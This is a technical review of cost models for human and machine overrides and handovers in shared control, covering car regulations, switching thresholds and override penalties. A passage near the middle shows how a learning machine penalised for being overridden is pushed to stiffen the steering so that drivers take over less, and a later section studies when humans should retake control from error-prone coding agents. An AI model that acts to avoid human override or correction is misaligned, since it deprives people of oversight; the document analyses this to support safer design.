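# Costs of human and machine overrides in shared control and handover design

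## Overrides, handovers and cost terms: the basic notions

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person and a machine both influence one system, at once or in turns. Engineers use it in cars, aircraft, medical and teleoperated robots, and devices for people with disabilities. In many of these systems, each party can overrule the other. To decide when that should happen, designers usually assign costs to it. These costs are numbers that represent effort, delay or danger, or that designers use to push a learning machine towards one kind of behaviour.

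A partly automated car on a motorway steers within its lane and holds its speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets out the approval rules for such cars in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), and the United Nations (2025) has since circulated amendments. The driver can take over the steering at any moment, and the force needed may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five litres of water. She can also take control of the speed by braking harder than the car does, and the assistance then stays off until she takes a separate step to turn it back on. If she presses the accelerator instead, the car resumes speed control automatically afterwards.

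The car can also overrule the driver. It must have an emergency braking system, which the ordinary speed assistance is not allowed to switch off. If a van ahead slows down and the driver ignores the collision warning because she plans to steer around the van at the last moment, the car brakes anyway. Under UNECE's emergency braking rules, she can still override the brakes by a conscious action such as steering or flooring the accelerator.

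### Blended and traded control

In blended control the system combines the two inputs at every moment. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, give the simplest version, a weighted average:

$$u = w\,u_a + (1-w)\,u_d, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

where $u_d$ is the driver's command, $u_a$ the automation's, and $w$ the automation's share of authority. If the driver steers for 10 degrees, the automation for 0, and $w$ is 0.3, the road wheels turn 7 degrees. The arithmetic holds literally only in a steer-by-wire car, where no shaft joins the steering wheel to the road wheels and software can mix two angles. With a conventional column both parties push on the same wheel, and the formula is at best a way of thinking about who supplies how much of the turning force. The mechanics also affect who prevails. On a conventional column, a driver who pushes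 hard enough wins; by wire, the automation can have the last word.

In traded control, command passes between the human and the machine, and only one of them holds it at a time. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) model this as a two-position switch in *Flip Co-op*. In a later version, *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) argue for the switch in long tasks because blending needs the operator's input at every step, whereas an operator with a switch can supervise and step in only when necessary. But supervisors stop paying attention. Marcano and colleagues class most advanced driver assistance on the market as traded control, and say its main drawback is that drivers overtrust it and then fail to regain control at short notice.

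Researchers define these terms differently. Marcano and colleagues use "shared control" only for blended control and treat traded control as separate, citing a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, cite the same two researchers for the opposite usage, in which "traded" means the human and machine control the vehicle at the same time and "shared" means they take turns. They also apply the blending weight to the driver, so a weight of 1 means full human control in their formula but full machine control in the one above. Some systems don't fit neatly into either category. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the machine controls the speed while the driver steers.

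### Overrides and handovers

A human override occurs when the person takes control from the machine, or replaces its action, without the machine having to accept the change. A machine override occurs when the machine replaces, limits or corrects the person's action. A handover is a transfer of control that one party offers or requests and the other accepts. Actual events can be hard to classify under these definitions.

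A driver who brushes the wheel with her forearm while reaching for her coffee has not overridden the car, because she did not mean to steer. If the car treated the touch as an override, it could leave nobody steering. UNECE's separate rules for automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself within a lane, therefore require a threshold of force and duration that screens out accidental touches. The threshold must also vary with signs of attention, such as whether the driver is looking at the road. A driver who nudges the wheel to avoid a pothole does override the machine, even if the assistance never switches off, because she deliberately replaces its steering for a second.

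Suppose a driver steers towards the next lane and the car pushes back. If she steers through the resistance, her action stands, and the push served as a warning. If the car holds its lane in spite of her, it has overridden her. UNECE allows an automated lane keeping system to reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input when that input creates an imminent risk of collision. Anti-lock brakes are also a machine override, because they limit the effect of the driver's foot on the brakes, though some researchers exclude them from shared control because no driver could do that job unaided.

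Between a gentle push on the steering wheel and a locked wheel, whether the machine is overriding the driver is a matter of degree. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek et al., 2021) counts any machine action that differs from the person's as an intervention. This definition works well when the choices are few and distinct, such as turning an engine on or off. In a blended system, it would mean that the machine overrides the driver at nearly every moment, because the combined command almost never exactly matches what the driver asked for. A designer who wants to include a cost term for overrides in such a system must first decide how large a deviation counts as one.

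A handover from an autopilot to a pilot depends on consent. Marcano and colleagues describe flying lessons in which instructor and student hold coupled controls. If an autopilot takes the instructor's place, it signals that it is ready to release the aircraft, and command passes when the pilot accepts. This is a handover even though the aircraft may move exactly as it would have if the pilot had grabbed the stick. If the autopilot disconnects without an answer, nobody has accepted command, and the pilot may not know that she now has it. Banik and Hovakimyan mention autopilot disengagements among the real incidents in which people and machines failed to coordinate a takeover.

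When the machine starts a handover, it issues a takeover request. If nobody responds, it falls back on a safe stop, such as slowing to a halt, which regulators call a minimal risk manoeuvre. Under UNECE's lane-keeping rules, the driver can also trigger a takeover request by deliberately operating the indicator, and so start a handover before taking control. A driver can also give consent without a handover. When a car proposes a lane change and the driver confirms it, she approves that one manoeuvre and command does not transfer.

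An attempted override may fail. *Flip-Team* includes an override probability, the chance that a person's attempt takes effect, and attributes it to interface delays, the rules that arbitrate between the parties, and the design of the system. *Flip Co-op* had attributed the same randomness to human intent. The two explanations should be kept separate because a faster interface helps a driver whose attempts fail but not one who never makes an attempt. In the *Flip-Team* model, a transfer that both parties request always succeeds, and the machine can gain command from the person only through such a transfer.

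### States, policies and cost-to-go

Engineers assign costs to these events using terms from control theory and from reinforcement learning, the training of machines by numerical reward. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's speed, the gap to the van and, in traded control, who is in command. An action is what a party does at one moment, such as braking, steering two degrees left, taking over or doing nothing. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Tan and colleagues include the person's latest action in the state that the machine observes, so the machine's policy can pass that action through or substitute another.

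A reward is a number that scores one step, with higher being better. A cost is the same score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. A cost term is any quantity that a designer adds to the objective a decision rule minimises, or subtracts from the reward it maximises. Two kinds matter most for overrides. A switching cost applies each time control changes hands or a party tries to change who has control. An intervention penalty applies to a learning machine, either when it overrides the person or when the person overrides it. These two cases have very different effects, so the term is useful only when it is clear which one is meant.

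Single steps are a poor guide to who should be in command, because a takeover that is awkward now may pay off for the next ten minutes. Hence the cost-to-go: the expected total cost from now to the end of the task, given who is in control. Say that roadworks lie ahead, with people working on foot beside the lane. The cost-to-go is 12 with the car in command and 5 with the driver, mostly because she will slow down for the workers and the car will not. Changing command is then worth 7. If the takeover itself costs 4 in effort and momentary risk, it is worth making, provided that it is sure to work. (A doubtful attempt has to promise more, by an amount that Banik and Hovakimyan derive exactly.)

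### Penalties and constraints

A designer who wants a machine to override people less often can set a price or a quota. With a penalty, each override costs a fixed amount $\lambda$. In the version of Tan and colleagues the machine's reward for a step becomes

$$r' = r - \lambda I,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the machine's action differs from the person's and 0 if it does not. With a constraint, the machine may override at most $N$ times in a task. Tan and colleagues implement the strict form by adding the number of remaining overrides to the state. Once that number reaches zero, the person's action always goes through. They also use a looser form, which limits only the average number.

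A penalty and a budget can produce the same overrides on one drive and different ones on the next. Suppose a dry drive has five moments at which an override would improve the outcome by 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points. A penalty of 3 per override yields three overrides, and so does a budget of three if the machine can predict well enough to save them for the best moments. On a wet night, the five gains are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The same penalty now yields five overrides, while the budget still allows only three, so the gains of 6 and 5 are lost. To get exactly three overrides with a penalty, the designer would have to set $\lambda$ between 2 and 4 for the dry drive and between 6 and 7 for the wet one.

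A penalty fixes the cost of each override but leaves the number of overrides open, while a constraint limits the number and leaves the cost open. Which is better depends on what overrides are for. A disabled player who wants to feel that she is the one playing a video game may reasonably insist on a limit. For emergency braking a limit would be absurd, because the system could use up its overrides just before it needed one to prevent a collision. With a finite penalty, it can still override whenever the gain is large enough. However, it is hard to know what the penalty $\lambda$ should be. Tan and colleagues note that the right value varies with the environment and the scale of the rewards. For example, doubling every other reward without changing $\lambda$ halves the penalty's relative weight.

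### Costs that describe and costs that steer

Some cost terms represent burdens that exist whether or not anyone models them. The takeover costs in *Flip-Team*, for example, represent cognitive load, attention switching and the risk of the transition. A driver who looks up from her phone to take over bears these burdens, and measuring them could show that the modeller's figure is wrong.

Other costs are incentives that exist only because a designer put them in an objective. One example is the penalty of Tan and colleagues, where $\lambda$ is meant to make the software intervene less, on the assumption that users like to keep control. Intervening does the software no harm, so no measurement of the software could reveal a true $\lambda$. One can judge $\lambda$ only by whether the behaviour it produces leaves users better off.

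A cost that describes and a cost that acts as an incentive look identical on paper, and a description starts to act as an incentive once a machine optimises an objective that contains it. For every cost, it helps to ask who bears it, who optimises against it and who set its size.

The driver feels the force needed to push through the steering assistance in her arms, and she weighs it, probably without noticing, when she considers stepping in. The manufacturer sets that force, within a limit fixed by UNECE. In *Flip-Team*, the person bears the human takeover cost and the modeller chooses its size. The person and the machine both optimise against it, because the model has them minimise one common cost. The machine's own takeover cost is odder, since a computer has no attention to switch. If it describes anything, it is presumably the risk to the people on board during the transfer. In the penalty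 of Tan and colleagues, $\lambda$ stands for the intrusion that the user bears, and the learning algorithm optimises against it. The designer either sets $\lambda$ directly or chooses a limit on interventions, and an update rule then adjusts $\lambda$ to meet that limit.

In the roadworks example, the takeover has a cost of 4 to the driver and a benefit of 7. If the 4 is an accurate measurement, it is useful as a description. A planner can see from it that a gain of 2 or 3 would not justify troubling the driver, and the driver can see that this takeover leaves everyone 3 points better off.

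Suppose a designer copies the same 4 into the reward of a learning machine, as a deduction each time the driver overrides it. The rest of the reward scores only smoothness and progress, not the safety of people standing beside the lane, so the 7 is missing and every override counts as a loss of 4. If the machine can also vary the stiffness of the steering, and a stiffer wheel would deter the driver from half of these takeovers, stiffening it cuts the average deduction from 4 to 2. Training therefore pushes the machine towards the stiff wheel, even though the average benefit to the people on the road falls from 3 to 1.5, not counting the extra effort at the wheel.

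The number was correct, but the machine's objective left out the 7. If the objective had included it as well, the stiff wheel would have lowered the machine's score by 1.5 and training would have discouraged it. This is why a takeover cost can be harmless in a model where both parties minimise the same complete cost. But a designer can include only the benefits she has thought of, and people often override machines because of something the designer left out. That gap gives a machine an incentive to avoid being overridden, which is why some researchers aim for safe interruptibility, the property that a learning machine neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

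## One cost model for takeovers in both directions

In the roadworks example, taking over cost the driver 4 and saved 7, so it was worth doing if it was certain to work. If it works only half the time, because the car sometimes mistakes a firm pull on the wheel for an accidental touch, the attempt still costs her 4 but the expected saving drops to 3.5. On these numbers, she should leave the car in command. If the car instead offered her control, and making the offer added a cost of 1, the total cost would be 5 for a certain saving of 7. Banik and Hovakimyan's model makes this comparison at every step of a task, for transfers of control in either direction between the person and the machine.

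The idea of planning transfers of control goes back to *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002). It describes software assistants that handled routine tasks for a research group, such as rescheduling a meeting when someone was going to be late. Earlier systems, including one that Horvitz and two colleagues described in 1999, compared the expected value of deciding alone with that of asking the user, and then committed to one or the other. Scerri and colleagues tried a rigid choice of this kind, but it failed badly because a user who didn't answer could hold up everyone else. They then had the assistant plan a sequence of steps, such as trying to decide alone, then postponing the meeting at a small cost, and then asking the user. The assistants made many thousands of such decisions over several months of daily use. In separate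 experiments, they made more decisions alone as the cost of transferring control rose.

Banik and Hovakimyan count this work among the heuristic approaches that lack principled criteria for switching. That seems a little unfair, because Scerri and colleagues chose their sequences by maximising expected value. The newer model adds a rule simple enough to write on one line.

### Who is in control, and what it costs

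At each time step, either the person or the machine controls a system in state $x$. Whoever is in control incurs a running cost, $g^H(x)$ for the person and $g^A(x)$ for the machine (the A stands for "autonomous"), which covers things like tracking error, energy and steering effort. At each step, each party can also act to change who is in control, or stay idle. Every such action incurs a takeover cost, $h$ for the person and $a$ for the machine, whether or not control changes hands.

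The person's attempt to override the machine succeeds with override probability $p$, while a transfer that both parties request always succeeds. The machine can't take control alone, and if it tries, it incurs the cost $a$ without gaining control. The model therefore doesn't cover automatic emergency braking, and $a$ is just the machine's share of the cost of a handover.

Both parties minimise the same expected total of running costs and takeover costs. Let $v^A$ be the cost-to-go if the machine is in control at the next step, and $v^H$ the cost-to-go if the person is. The difference

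$$D = v^A - v^H$$

is the extra cost of leaving the machine in control. In the roadworks example it is 7. Both quantities assume that the parties choose well from then on, including any later transfers. This keeps $D$ from growing without limit on a long drive, because a machine that drives badly can give up control one step later.

### Doing nothing, overriding or handing over

When the machine is in control, there are three options worth considering. Their expected costs, measured against doing nothing, are:

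| Option | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0$ |
| Human override | $h - pD$ |
| Agreed handover | $h + a - D$ |

Attempting an override is better than doing nothing when $pD > h$, or $D > h/p$. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a person who keeps trying needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so $h/p$ is the average cost of a successful takeover.

An override attempt fails with probability $1-p$. A handover removes that risk, which saves $(1-p)D$ on average but adds the cost $a$ of the machine's cooperation. A handover is therefore better than an override when $D > a/(1-p)$. It is better than doing nothing when $D > h + a$.

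It follows that an override can be the best option only when $D$ lies between $h/p$ and $a/(1-p)$. This range exists only if

$$p > \frac{h}{h+a}.$$

At this critical value, all three thresholds meet at $D = h + a$. Below the critical value, an override is never the lowest-cost option, because whenever $D$ is large enough to justify an unreliable override attempt, a handover costs less.

Banik and Hovakimyan use $h = 0.35$ and $a = 0.2$ in their running example, so the critical value is $0.35/0.55$, or about 0.64. With $p = 0.7$, doing nothing is best when $D$ is below 0.50, overriding is best between 0.50 and 0.67, and handing over is best above 0.67. With $p = 0.4$, overriding is never best, and handing over is best once $D$ exceeds 0.55. The table gives the costs for four values of $D$, where negative numbers are savings.

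| $D$ | Override, $p=0.7$ | Override, $p=0.4$ | Handover | Best at $p=0.7$ | Best at $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.15 | nothing | nothing |
| 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.11 | −0.05 | override | handover |
| 0.80 | −0.21 | 0.03 | −0.25 | handover | handover |
| 1.00 | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 | handover | handover |

The person should override when a moderate amount is at stake but wait for the machine's cooperation when a lot is, because a failed attempt wastes more when $D$ is large. This assumes that the machine registers $D$ and responds to it. At the roadworks the car doesn't slow down for the workers, and a car that fails to register the danger is unlikely to offer control in response. If no handover is on offer, the critical value no longer matters, and the driver should override whenever $D > h/p$, however unreliable her attempts are. At $p = 0.4$, this threshold is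 0.875.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) describes the critical value as the point at which human intervention becomes cost-effective, but this is true only in comparison with a handover. A designer can therefore lower the critical value by raising the machine's cost $a$, without making the person's overrides less costly or more reliable. If $a$ rises from 0.2 to 0.35, for example, the critical value falls from 0.64 to 0.5 only because the handover has become worse.

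### Handing control back

When the person is in control, passing command to the machine costs $h + a$ and changes the cost-to-go by $D$. The transfer is worthwhile only if $D < -(h+a)$, meaning that giving the machine control reduces the cost-to-go by more than the transfer costs. The override probability does not affect this condition, because this transfer requires both the person and the machine to take part.

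Together, the rules keep control from changing hands while $D$ is between $-(h+a)$ and the smaller of $h/p$ and $h+a$. With $h = 0.35$, $a = 0.2$ and $p = 0.7$, the person keeps control until the machine is better by 0.55, and the machine keeps control until the person is better by 0.50. A thermostat works the same way when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't start and stop all day. If both takeover costs were zero and every override worked, control would change hands each time $D$ changed sign.

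To find $D$, one works backwards from the end of the task:

$$v^A_k = g^A + v^A_{k+1} + \min(0,\; h - pD,\; h + a - D)$$

$$v^H_k = g^H + v^H_{k+1} + \min(0,\; h + a + D)$$

In the running example, the error shrinks by 9% per step under the person and by 6% under the machine. Each step costs 1.2 times the squared error under the person and 1.0 times under the machine. Over a task of 40 steps, $D$ is −0.11 at the last step, because no time remains for the person's better steering to offset the higher cost. $D$ is positive when six or more steps remain, and it levels off at about 0.70 earlier in the task. At $p = 0.7$, this value is just above the range where an override is best, so a handover is best, though it beats an override by only about 0.01.

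Banik and Hovakimyan vary $p$ in this example and find no overrides until $p$ reaches about 0.68, somewhat above the critical value of 0.64. Just above the critical value, the range of $D$ in which an override is best is so narrow that $D$ skips over it between steps. At $p = 0.9$, an override is best at 32 of the 40 steps.

The figures for $D$, $h$ and $a$ in this example all multiply the squared error. Doubling the error quadruples everything, including the takeover costs, so the choice stays the same. The rule depends on how much of the task remains, not on how far the system has drifted. When the state has several dimensions, the direction of the error matters, but its size still doesn't. This lets one compute the whole policy in advance, but it is hard to defend as a description of people. A driver who has to put down her phone and find her bearings must make that effort even if the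 car is exactly in the middle of its lane, where the formula sets her takeover cost at zero. The general version of the model allows any non-negative takeover cost, which avoids this problem but loses the simple solution.

### A missing comparison in the published rule

The rule in *Flip Co-op* and in both Flip-Team papers differs slightly from the one above. It leaves the machine in control whenever $D$ is below $h/p$, calls for an override when $D$ lies between $h/p$ and $a/(1-p)$, and calls for a handover in all other cases. The proofs compare an override with doing nothing and with a handover, but they never compare a handover with doing nothing. (This finding and the figures that follow from it are this text's own calculation, not a result from the papers.)

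The omission is harmless when $p$ is above the critical value, because an override then becomes worthwhile before a handover does. Below the critical value, $h/p$ is larger than $h+a$, and the published rule leaves the machine in control over a range where a handover would have a lower cost. With $p = 0.4$, the range runs from 0.55 to 0.875. The running example settles at about 0.70, where a handover would reduce the cost by 0.15 but the published rule still leaves the machine in control.

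Only the list of cases is wrong. The model defines the best choice as the option with the lowest cost, so software that computes this minimum directly would get the right answer. However, Banik and Hovakimyan computed the running example in *Flip-Team* with step-by-step formulas that use the published list. At $p = 0.55$, they describe a best policy that alternates between switching and not switching, but comparing all the options directly gives no such pattern. If the machine is in control, a handover is best at every step up to the thirtieth, and doing nothing is best after that. The published list gives almost the same result, with the last handover one step earlier, so the missing comparison doesn't explain the alternation.

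The 2025 version's formulas for linear systems also give $D$ the wrong sign when the machine is in control. *Flip-Team* corrects this.

### Success of an attempt or willingness to make one

The threshold $h/p$ makes sense only if $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, as in *Flip-Team*. *Principled Authority Switching* uses the same equations, but its $p$ is mainly the person's propensity to intervene, which is lower when she is tired or trusts the machine. The equations should then be different. If $p$ is the chance that she acts at all, she incurs $h$ only when she acts, and the expected cost of relying on her is $p(h - D)$ instead of $h - pD$. An override is then better than doing nothing whenever $D > h$, however reluctant she is to act.

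The difference matters when estimating $p$. Banik and Hovakimyan propose using the share of steps at which the person overrode the machine, out of those at which the machine was in control and had not requested a handover. Suppose a car responds to every override attempt, but its driver overrides it only once in 50 such steps because it rarely needs correcting. The estimate is then 0.02, which raises the threshold $h/p$ from 0.35 to 17.5. The better the car has driven, the more a takeover would have to save before the rule recommended one. The chance of success should instead be estimated as the share of her attempts that worked.

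They also advise designers to alert the operator or reduce the switching costs if the estimate falls below the critical value. An alert might help an operator whose attention has lapsed, but not one whose attempts the interface ignores. If the estimate stays above the critical value, they suggest the operator may be intervening too much. That is possible if $p$ measures willingness, but if it measures success, a designer should want a value close to 1.

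### What the simulations found

In each simulation, a formula that corrects errors in a fixed way takes the place of a human participant. Banik and Hovakimyan chose the value of $p$ and gave it to the algorithm.

*Principled Authority Switching* simulates a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that must descend to a target height in 30 steps. The simulated human corrects errors faster than the machine but at a higher cost. The simulation sets $h$ to 0.3 and $a$ to 0.2. It sets $p$ to 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 at the end.

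| Policy | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching by the model | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human when the error exceeds a limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Switching by the model therefore costs 6% less than always using the human and 11% less than always using the machine. In the paper's conclusion, Banik and Hovakimyan claim savings of 35% and 47%, but nothing in their results supports those figures. Elsewhere, they also give the time under human control as 59%.

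The error limit did worse than either the human or the machine alone. This rule gives the human control when the tracking error exceeds 1 and returns it to the machine when the error falls below 1. Many engineers would try a rule like this first. Bad timing is a more likely cause of the poor result than the unnecessary switches Banik and Hovakimyan blame, because the rule switched only half as often as the best policy. It gives the human control when the error is large, which is when a takeover costs most in this model. The quadrotor also starts far from its target, during the phase in which $p$ is only 0.3. Without a breakdown of the costs, it's hard to know how much each of these contributed.

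Their account of the best policy doesn't fit their theory either. The critical value is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, so with $p = 0.3$ an override can't be the best option in the first nine steps. Yet they say the human overrides continuously through the early phase while the machine stays idle. If $D$ was above 0.5, a handover would have had a lower cost, and if it was below 0.5, doing nothing would have been better.

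In *Flip-Team*, a simulated car keeps to the centre of its lane at 15 metres per second for three seconds. For a starting error of a given size, the worst-case cost is 270.19 if the machine always drives, 222.54 if the human always drives, and 230.20 with switches at fixed intervals. With the model's switching policy, it is 219.79 if the machine starts in control and 219.54 if the human does. Banik and Hovakimyan report a saving of almost 19%, but that is relative to the machine always driving. The saving is only about 1% relative to the human always driving, so nearly all the benefit comes from giving control to the better driver, and the timing of the switches adds very little. The gap in the published rule applies here as well, because $p$ is 0.6 and the critical value is 0.67, though it affects only a narrow range of $D$.

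In *Flip Co-op*, a simulated vehicle follows a straight road, a left-hand bend and another straight. The human's chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.8 on the way into the bend and falls back afterwards. In one scenario the machine drives a large part of the route, including the bend, and in another the human drives nearly all of it. The policy also depends on who starts in control. In the second scenario, the human takes over almost immediately if the machine starts, and keeps control until near the end if she starts. Banik and Hovakimyan don't compare the total cost with that of simpler policies here, so the simulation shows how the rule behaves but not how much it reduces the cost.

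### When the two parties count costs differently

So far, the person and the machine have minimised the same cost. *Flip Co-op* includes an extension in which each minimises its own cost. Banik and Hovakimyan suspect that $p$ is less than 1 because the two parties' objectives don't match, so in the extension they set $p$ to 1 and represent the mismatch directly.

This makes the problem much harder, because each party now has its own cost-to-go for each of the two possible controllers, and all four depend on one another. To keep the problem manageable, they restrict it to what game theorists call a potential game. In such a game, whenever one party alone changes its action, a single function shared by both parties changes by exactly as much as that party's cost. One can then find stable pairs of actions from this function alone.

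A potential game requires both parties to value the difference between human and machine control equally:

$$D_{\text{person}} = D_{\text{machine}}$$

The condition matters only while the person is in control. If the machine is in control and $p$ is 1, the person alone decides who drives next, and the condition holds whatever the costs are. She takes over when $D$, as she counts it, exceeds her takeover cost.

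The parties can still disagree about a lot. Suppose the driver counts tedium as a cost of 2 per minute throughout the trip, no matter who is driving, while the machine's objective leaves it out. Tedium adds the same amount to both of her costs-to-go, so it cancels when she subtracts one from the other. The machine can also value her takeover cost differently than she does.

But in the roadworks example, $D$ is 7 for the driver, mostly because of the danger to the people beside the lane. If the machine's objective omits that danger, its own $D$ may be zero or even negative, and the condition fails. So the extension works when a person and a machine disagree about how costly the trip is, provided that they agree on how much better one of them is at driving. This excludes many of the disagreements that lead people to override machines. Games with separate human and machine rewards can represent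 those disagreements, but without the condition they lose the single function that made this game easy to solve.

### Learning when to switch

To use the thresholds, a designer needs to know $D$, which depends on how well each party drives, but the designer may know little about the human driver. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, developed an algorithm that learns from experience how each party behaves and how the surroundings respond, and so learns when to switch. The designer still sets all the costs.

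If every switch costs the same, the total cost of a drive is:

$$C = E + m_H T_H + m_A T_A + sN$$

Here $E$ is the cost of what happens on the road, such as the damage from hitting a stone. The human is in control for $T_H$ steps, at a cost of $m_H$ per step, and the machine for $T_A$ steps, at $m_A$ per step. Control switches between them $N$ times, and $s$ is the switching cost. Banik and Hovakimyan's model includes the cost of the person's time in her running cost $g^H$. Separating it here makes its role easier to distinguish from that of the switching cost.

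Suppose that in dense traffic the human saves 1 point per step compared with the machine, her time costs 0.4 per step, and each switch costs 1.5. Bringing her in gains 0.6 per step and costs 3 for the two switches, so it is worthwhile only if the stretch of traffic is longer than five steps. If her time cost 1.1 per step instead, no stretch would be long enough to justify bringing her in. The cost of her time determines how bad the traffic must be before she is worth calling, and the switching cost determines how long it must last. Ten minutes of her time cost the same in one spell as in ten one-minute spells, but the single spell takes two switches and the ten short ones take twenty. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues include the switching cost because every transfer places an additional mental load on the human.

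The algorithm splits each step into two layers. First, whoever is chosen to be in control takes an action, with probabilities that depend on that party's habits. The action then leads to a new situation, with probabilities that depend on the road. An ordinary learning algorithm would merge the two layers and learn, for example, how often putting Anna in control in heavy traffic leads to a collision. If Ben replaced Anna, it would have to start again. Because this algorithm estimates the layers separately, it can keep what it has learned about the road and only has to learn how Ben drives.

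Before each drive, the algorithm plans as if the drivers and the road were as favourable as the data so far allow. This gives it a reason to try a driver for which it has little data. If that driver performs badly, the estimate falls and the algorithm stops choosing it. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that the regret, the total extra cost compared with the best possible switching policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero.

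They tested the algorithm on a simulated road with three lanes, in drives of ten steps. Driving over grass had a cost of 2, hitting a stone 4 and hitting another car 10. They had trained the machine on drives that began with no other cars, so it drove almost perfectly on an empty road and badly in traffic. The simulated human misjudged the cost of each cell ahead by a random amount, which made her worse than the machine on an empty road but better in traffic. The algorithm learned to use the machine in light traffic and switch to the human as traffic got heavier. When her time and the switches had no cost, it gave her control more often.

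With one human and one machine, the algorithm did about as well as a standard one over 20,000 drives, although its guaranteed upper bound on regret was higher. With ten different humans, each paired with the same machine on similar roads, the algorithm shared what it had learned about the road across all ten pairs and had clearly lower regret than ten separate copies of the standard one.

This method would be hard to use as it stands in a real car. The algorithm learns by giving control to people and machines whose performance is still uncertain, and its optimism favours the most uncertain ones. In a simulation, a collision only adds a penalty of 10 points before the next drive begins. The method also assumes that control passes whenever the algorithm calls for a switch, without anyone having to agree, so $p$ is in effect 1. And it assumes that people drive the same way whether they have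 been driving for an hour or have just taken over, which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge is often false.

*Shared Autonomy*, a short demonstration abstract by Banik and Hovakimyan, describes how to learn the costs-to-go in their own model when the costs or the system's behaviour are unknown. They train neural networks on records of past interactions to estimate the cost-to-go under each party, and transfer control when the difference between the two estimates exceeds the switching cost. They report that the learned policies did better than leaving one party in control throughout, but the results are preliminary and they give no figures.

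### When errors make further errors more likely

In the models so far, a mistake changes the cost-to-go only through its effect on the present state, such as the car's position in the lane. But a mistake can also be a sign that more are coming. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study this for AI agents that write software over long sessions. In one session, the agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already seen the code for it.

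Yan and colleagues model the rate of errors with a Hawkes process, in which each past error raises the rate above a baseline by an amount that fades with time. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. To check whether it fits real agents, Yan and colleagues compared it with a model that ignored past errors, using 78 coding sessions that were not used to fit either model. The Hawkes model better predicted the timing of the 52 errors in those sessions, and it also did better on a separate set of 950 task runs. They call the analysis exploratory, and the error labels are provisional.

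The model also includes costs for operating the project, supervising it and switching control. A human can direct the work and choose how carefully to check it, or can leave it to the agent. In simulations, always using the human produced the best final quality at the highest operating cost, while always using the agent produced the lowest quality at the lowest cost. A learned switching policy scored better overall than either. The simulations assume that checking reduces the chance that one error leads to another. The session data show only that past errors help predict later ones, so the benefit of taking over remains an assumption.

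In the earlier model's terms, each error raises $D$ for a while. If switching had no cost, the human might step in after a single error and leave as soon as the risk had faded. With a switching cost, it makes sense to wait until several errors close together have pushed $D$ past the threshold, and then to stay until the agent's advantage outweighs the cost of switching back. This requires the human to notice errors as they happen, as Yan and colleagues assume. They point out that if she learns of errors late, more can build up before she takes over, so it may be worth supervising the agent for longer even when nothing seems wrong.

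## Charging the machine for overriding the person

A machine that can replace a driver's action at any moment has to estimate when its own action would be better. Let $\Delta$ be the estimated improvement from overriding her, measured over the rest of the drive. If the machine's objective contains only the speed and safety of the journey, it will override her whenever $\Delta$ is above zero, however slightly. Hardly anyone chooses the best action at every moment, so her own actions would rarely be carried out.

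Some of these overrides wouldn't help. The machine's estimates contain errors, so the action with the highest estimate tends to be one that the machine has overestimated. The less it has learned about a situation, the more often its estimates will show an improvement where there is none.

*Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a performance criterion can leave the person little control. It simulates cars that follow one another at very short gaps, with a driver who wants to take back the accelerator and brake. The controller blends her commands with the machine's, and the machine's objective rewards smooth following but not doing what she wants. Disturbances died out along the line of cars only while her share of authority was below 32.7%, so a designer who cared only about damping them would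 stop the takeover about a third of the way through.

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per override, the machine overrides only when $\Delta > \lambda$, rather than whenever $\Delta > 0$. Tan and colleagues illustrate the effect in a small grid world, where reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping into water loses 10. A simulated person follows a mediocre route, and an assistant can replace any of her moves. They trained six assistants, with penalties from 3 down to 0. With a high penalty, the assistant overrode her only when she was about to step into the water. Assistants with lower penalties also corrected her route to the goal.

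So the penalty separated rescues from mere improvements only because the deduction for falling into the water was much larger than the deduction for a detour. If the deduction for a detour had also been 10 points, no value of $\lambda$ would have separated the two kinds of override.

### A budget, a price and a price that adjusts itself

The budget method of Tan and colleagues, which caps the overrides in each task, contains a penalty as well. The machine's reward at each step is

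$$r' = \begin{cases} r - \lambda & \text{if } b = 0 \text{ and the machine still tries to override} \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $b$ is the number of overrides left. Here $\lambda$ only discourages attempts that would have no effect because the budget has run out, while the overrides within the budget are free.

To spare the designer the search for a good $\lambda$ in the penalty method, Tan and colleagues let the user state the share of steps, $c'$, on which she is willing to be overridden, and adjust the penalty after every step:

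$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(I - c')$$

As before, $I$ is 1 on a step with an override and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty $\lambda$ adjusts, and $\lambda$ cannot fall below zero. Suppose she accepts being overridden on 10% of steps and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Each override then raises the penalty by 0.009, and each step without one lowers it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when the machine overrides her on one step in ten.

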